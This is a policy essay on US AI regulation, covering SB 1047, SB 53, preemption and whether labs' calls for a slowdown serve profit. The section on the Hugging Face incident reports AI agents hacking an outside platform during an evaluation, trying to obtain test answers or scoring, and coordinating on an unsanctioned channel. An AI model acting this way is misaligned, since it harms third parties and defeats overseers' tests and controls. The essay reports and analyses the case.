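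But none of this supports a rule based on use. If small models can be dangerous, the remedy is to test more models, or to choose which ones to test by their capabilities. A rule based on use works for banks and hospitals because inspectors can visit them, but not for somebody who wants help with a pathogen and will not report it. It also comes too late if a thief copies the weights before release, or if the developer publishes them and the model later proves dangerous. Calvin responded to the veto in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, saying that catastrophic threats "may materialize quickly".

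The complaint about basic functions is even weaker. SB 1047 placed its duties on the developer of a model, so a company that used the model to summarize emails had no duties under it. The developer had to test the model once before release, with later reviews, no matter how many harmless uses customers found for it.

One law can also use both approaches. The EU AI Act regulates hiring software by its use and the largest general-purpose models by the computing used to train them, because biased rankings and biological weapons are different problems. Palmer disliked that law too, so his support for Newsom's argument probably does not mean he supports strict rules on high-risk uses.

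### SB 53, a year later

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. The announcement from the governor's office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents it as a way to protect the public while the industry keeps growing. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as stricter than SB 53. Palmer does not seem to have written about SB 53.

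| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, in force since January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers whose yearly revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Safety plan | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | Allowed, with a published report |
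| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 mostly requires companies to disclose what they are doing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also lists whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, both of which SB 1047 included. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not let the state hold a company to any safety standard beyond the one in the company's own plan.

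In his veto message, Newsom objected to a threshold based on computing, but a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations (first row of the table). He may have changed his mind about size, but it seems more likely that his real objection was to the burden the first bill imposed, since the new law changed that burden.

### Who should set the rules?

Companies that operate nationally would rather obey one law than fifty. Congress can give them a single law through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that this happens when state and federal law conflict, or when Congress intends to regulate a whole field by itself.

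In 2025 the House of Representatives put a much blunter version in its budget bill, a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws aimed specifically at AI. Palmer also wrote about this moratorium, but the "original provision" he described was not the House's flat ban. This may be because the Senate later rewrote the ban as a condition on federal broadband money.

Two Republican senators, Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz, then agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium with exceptions for some state laws. Blackburn had worried about the moratorium's effect on laws that protect children online and consumers' privacy. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*, opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. The compromise collapsed. Hendrix (2025) reported in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws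 in Budget Vote* that the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium. The senators were less united than the margin suggests, because Cruz and others who voted to remove the moratorium still wanted to limit state laws.

The case for preemption rests on the cost of complying with many different laws. AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, accepted that this cost is real, especially for small firms, but knew of no case where obeying one state AI law meant breaking another. It also pointed out that preemption traditionally replaces state rules with federal ones, whereas the moratorium would have put nothing in their place.

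The cost of differing state rules depends on the kind of law. SB 53 applies to a few rich companies with large legal departments. A law on hiring software can affect every employer that uses such software, and an employer with staff in ten states may have to follow ten versions. The argument for a single national rule is therefore much stronger for hiring than for advanced models, although the worst dangers from advanced models cross state lines and are a natural subject for federal law.

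Republicans in Congress tried again in November 2025 to secure preemption, this time through the annual defense bill, but that attempt failed too. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, called it a last-minute attempt and argued that nobody can settle the division of authority over AI "in a single stroke". On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. As Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) stresses, a president cannot override state laws, so the order relied on other kinds of pressure, including lawsuits and conditions on federal funding. The Justice Department moved against Colorado's law the following spring.

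Eight days after the order, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which sets safety rules for advanced models. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), New York and California were now setting the country's rules in practice. The technology industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the final text because it largely followed California's law, which reduced the patchwork of state rules. States can evidently achieve some of the uniformity of a national standard by copying each other's laws, though nothing obliges them to do so.

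In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national AI law. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the proposal would override state laws on developers' liability, shield developers from lawsuits and create no new regulator. It also warns that a lack of consensus could keep the plan from passing. Part of the disagreement is among Republicans. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* (2026) discusses the proposal alongside a sweeping bill from Blackburn, who helped defeat the moratorium in 2025.

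## Palmer's 2026 argument that AI companies want regulation for profit

In the summer of 2026, while the White House's proposal for a national AI law was before Congress, the heads of the three leading AI companies were asking for regulation. Palmer responded on 27 September with an essay, "The AI Slowdown Is a Sales Pitch". He argued that the companies could slow down on their own, but wanted governments to make them do it because regulation would be good for business. He said certification would turn an unknown legal risk into a cost that investors can price, mark the large companies as safe, and make it more expensive for rivals, including developers of open-weight models, to enter the market.

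Palmer accuses AI companies of regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. This is compatible with his older complaint that regulation holds companies back, because a rule that burdens a whole industry can still help its largest companies if it burdens their rivals more.

### The three proposals

The essay describes three plans, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares each to an existing regulator.

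In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Axios describes this as a power to block releases from the first day. The framework Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is more tentative. It suggests that lawmakers might begin with something lighter, or let the agency act only through the courts.

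Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, prefers a body like FINRA, which is private, funded by the American brokers it oversees, and federally supervised. Constantin (2026) explains in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that this body would vet the most advanced models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. Reviews would be voluntary at first but could become a condition of selling in the market. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that the three companies were already working on such a body twelve days before Palmer's essay.

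Altman bases his proposal on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He wants a forum led by the United States to certify countries and companies. Those that comply would get access to advanced models and markets in return.

Palmer's charge fits some of the three proposals better than others. An industry-funded body is the easiest to capture, because the companies pay its staff. Altman's forum could do the most damage to foreign rivals, since a company without a certificate might lose its customers. Amodei's agency would leave the companies with the least control.

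### Legal risk and the share sales

An investor who buys shares in an AI company has to guess how much future lawsuits and government orders will cost the company. Suppose the investor puts the chance of a $50 billion loss between 1% and 10%. The expected loss is then between $500 million and $5 billion, and a cautious investor will assume the higher figure. A certificate that reliably brought the chance down to 1% could be worth billions to the company, even if the testing cost a few hundred million dollars.

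AI companies do face uncertainty about regulation. Axios reports that the government restricted or delayed access to advanced models twice that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and calls this improvised regulation. A company about to sell shares would surely prefer a known test with a known timetable.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both planning to sell shares to the public. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was advertising a potential market of $30 trillion as it prepared its offering. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* links both companies' record lobbying to their stock-market debuts.

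The lobbying figures are also correct. Quartz (2026) puts Anthropic's federal lobbying for the first half of 2026 above $3.5 million, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. But several other technology companies spend more, as the second-quarter figures from the campaign group Issue One show:

| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | $5.3 million |
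| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

These lobbying totals are weak evidence for Palmer's argument because they do not separate lobbying for rules from lobbying against them. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic lobbied on export controls and cybersecurity as well as safety standards.

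The text of the companies' proposals is better evidence, and the proposals differ. Anthropic's framework states that complying with federal rules should give a company neither immunity nor a presumption against liability under state law. Anthropic also opposes preemption unless Congress first passes rules at least as strong as those the framework recommends. A company that mainly wanted to limit its legal risk would hardly ask for this. A certificate would not settle a case, but it might still help Anthropic in court because American courts often accept compliance with a safety standard as evidence of care.

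OpenAI's framework, also from June 2026, fits Palmer's argument better. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the framework described preemption in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk, the thresholds or the bodies that would assess it. If Congress put preemption first too, companies might escape state laws before anyone had worked out the federal tests.

Shares lost about $3 trillion in value in November 2026. President Trump blamed the Democrats' success in the midterm elections, and some commentators thought that investors were fleeing regulation. In *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, MacCarthy and Klaus (2026) reject this account because AI shares were already falling before the election. They cite an October estimate by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030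 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. If they are right, investors worry more about revenue than about lawsuits, and a certificate will help the share price mainly if it brings in customers.

### A mark of safety, and the cost of entry

Certification might well help an AI company win customers, since a bank choosing between two suppliers can easily justify picking the certified one. But Amodei's tests cover catastrophic risks, so the bank would be wrong to take the certificate as evidence that a model ranks job applicants fairly.

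A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue than a large one's. If testing, security and paperwork cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 25% for one that earns $200 million. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, similarly argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that Amodei's plan would drive smaller ones out.

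A size threshold addresses much of this. Anthropic's framework covers a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The $200 million company would be exempt unless it spent more than five times its revenue on that research and development. The framework would cover some open-weight developers but not others. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the compute threshold, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model exceeds it and Meta easily exceeds the spending threshold.

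Anthropic's head of state government relations told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the threshold. WIRED replied that a handful soon might, since a competitive model now costs billions of dollars to develop. This seriously weakens the defense, because the threshold would cover the few start-ups that could take customers from Anthropic and exempt small firms that were never going to threaten the leading companies.

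Amodei's answer is to test the most advanced models more strictly than those behind them. In a post on X, he wrote that Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller competitors. He gave California's SB 53 as an example. It exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, though he claimed it exempts them from all. Still, graduated tests would help a start-up that has just crossed the threshold, as would a common fund to pay for evaluators, another idea in Anthropic's framework.

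Neither would give an exempt company a certificate to show its customers. Lawmakers could fix this by letting small developers opt into a cheap version of the test.

The companies' public positions on open-weight models do not fully fit Palmer's argument. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting such models, organized by Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang. Signing a letter commits a company to little, and ten days earlier Hassabis had warned in an interview with Axios (2026) that dangerous capabilities could be in open models beyond any government's control within 18 months. But the letter still weakens the claim that the big companies are united against open weights.

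The main difficulty for open-weight models is that Anthropic's framework would, in extreme cases, let an agency restrict access to a model already in use. A developer that had published the weights could not comply. Large developers might therefore stop publishing their best models, and smaller firms that build on them would lose access, even though the rule exempts those firms.

### Why not slow down alone?

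Amodei (2026) had answered Palmer's main question two weeks earlier in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the access an employee has. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Amodei thought parts of the second would need government support because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.

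The legal difficulty is largely antitrust law. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. An article in Lawfare argues that fear of this discourages AI companies from cooperating, even on safety. A company would need a government to remove this obstacle.

Competition is the other obstacle. Staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta acknowledged in a letter in July that no company could risk slowing down alone, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation with a standard example from game theory. Two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each does best if it races while the other slows down, and worst if it slows down while the other races. Each is therefore better off racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with a result they like less than a joint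 slowdown. A rule that binds both companies can give them the joint slowdown that neither could reach by its own choice, provided someone can check that they obey it. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies want government-backed guidance partly for that reason.

Palmer's question can be answered without assuming that AI companies are making a sales pitch, because a company can sincerely want to slow down, be free to do so, and still ask for a law.

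Still, the answer does not rule out a commercial motive. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but a company that thought the danger serious enough could accept losing that advantage. Amodei would presumably reply that someone less careful would then take the lead, so the loss would do little for safety. This is plausible, but every leading company can make the same argument about the others.

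Karpf objects that Anthropic is currently ahead of its competitors, so it is a poor choice to decide how fast the whole industry moves. A general slowdown would preserve its lead. Amodei says he wants to slow only the best models and let others catch up, which would shrink that lead. A good test of Palmer's theory is whether Anthropic would support a law that slowed only the best models. Congress has not yet passed one.

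For now, the best evidence is what the company does to its own disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported in November that outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and outlined legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. Letting evaluators in is somewhat risky for a company about to sell shares, because they may find something embarrassing, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

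### Does the motive matter?

Economists call this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists", a term Bruce Yandle coined in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because their legal competitors were closed that day, but their profits did not make the laws good or bad.

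In the same way, a test that catches a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon is worth having even if it raises Anthropic's share price. The commercial motive is a reason to read the companies' drafts suspiciously, especially the parts on liability, preemption, thresholds and who pays the evaluators. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that design choices will determine whether a FINRA-style body works. Palmer's argument is a much weaker reason to reject outside testing altogether. Academics and AI skeptics were calling for a slowdown before the companies' scientists joined them, and most of those earlier critics hold no shares in the companies.

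### Altman's changes of position

Altman's public statements best support Palmer's suspicion. In May 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. According to Frontier Voices, a site that summarizes AI leaders' statements, he and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also proposed an international inspection body that year. Two years later, he told senators that a European-style system of prior approval would be disastrous. In February 2026 he said that no country had yet found the right rules, and warned against concentrating power in the name of safety. By late July he was telling reporters that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow development.

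These changes may reflect OpenAI's interests. In 2023 the company was ahead, and licenses would have protected its lead. In 2025 an approval requirement would have delayed its products. By 2026, in Karpf's judgment, Anthropic was beating it, and a slowdown would give OpenAI a chance to catch up.

Altman's record cannot really confirm this theory, because the theory accounts equally well for a leader who wants regulation, a leader who opposes it and a follower who wants it. The dangers of the models do not explain his record either, because he asked for licenses when the models were weakest and opposed licenses when the models were stronger. Politics explains it somewhat better. The Senate was receptive to regulation in 2023, the Trump administration was hostile to it in 2025, and by the summer of 2026 officials were holding up releases anyway.

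### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July and said it had intentionally left safeguards off. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

That month, Fortune reported that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test. The independent evaluator METR differed slightly in an investigation published in August, concluding that their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

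The title of Palmer's companion post to the September essay, "The Emergence of Organizational Intelligence", suggests that what surprised him was the agents' organization. METR's findings support that emphasis. A cybersecurity test without safeguards is meant to produce attacks, though not on an outside company, whereas OpenAI had tried to prevent the agents from cooperating.

This makes it harder to dismiss the slowdown as a sales pitch. Amodei cites the incident and AI's growing role in building its successors as his two reasons for slowing down. He fears that a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. Amodei has a product to sell, but METR's findings do not depend on his forecast.

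But the incident is a poor argument for certificates. It happened during a company's own testing, so an agency that examined models only before their release could have missed it. Evaluators inside the company, the part of Amodei's plan that does least to keep out rivals, would have had a better chance of noticing it.

### OpenAI's proposal for capability limits

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the plan alongside Amodei's.

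OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, and improving to one in ten lowers its perplexity to 10. More precisely, perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next.

Palmer's point about the cost of entry applies less well to this plan than to certification, because a limit on capability binds the most advanced developers first and others can keep improving until they reach it. The antitrust problem remains, since the plan would be an agreement among competitors to hold back their products.

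The use of perplexity as the measure may be a greater weakness. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought the limit would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan works for a competitor, but he published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate on the idea.
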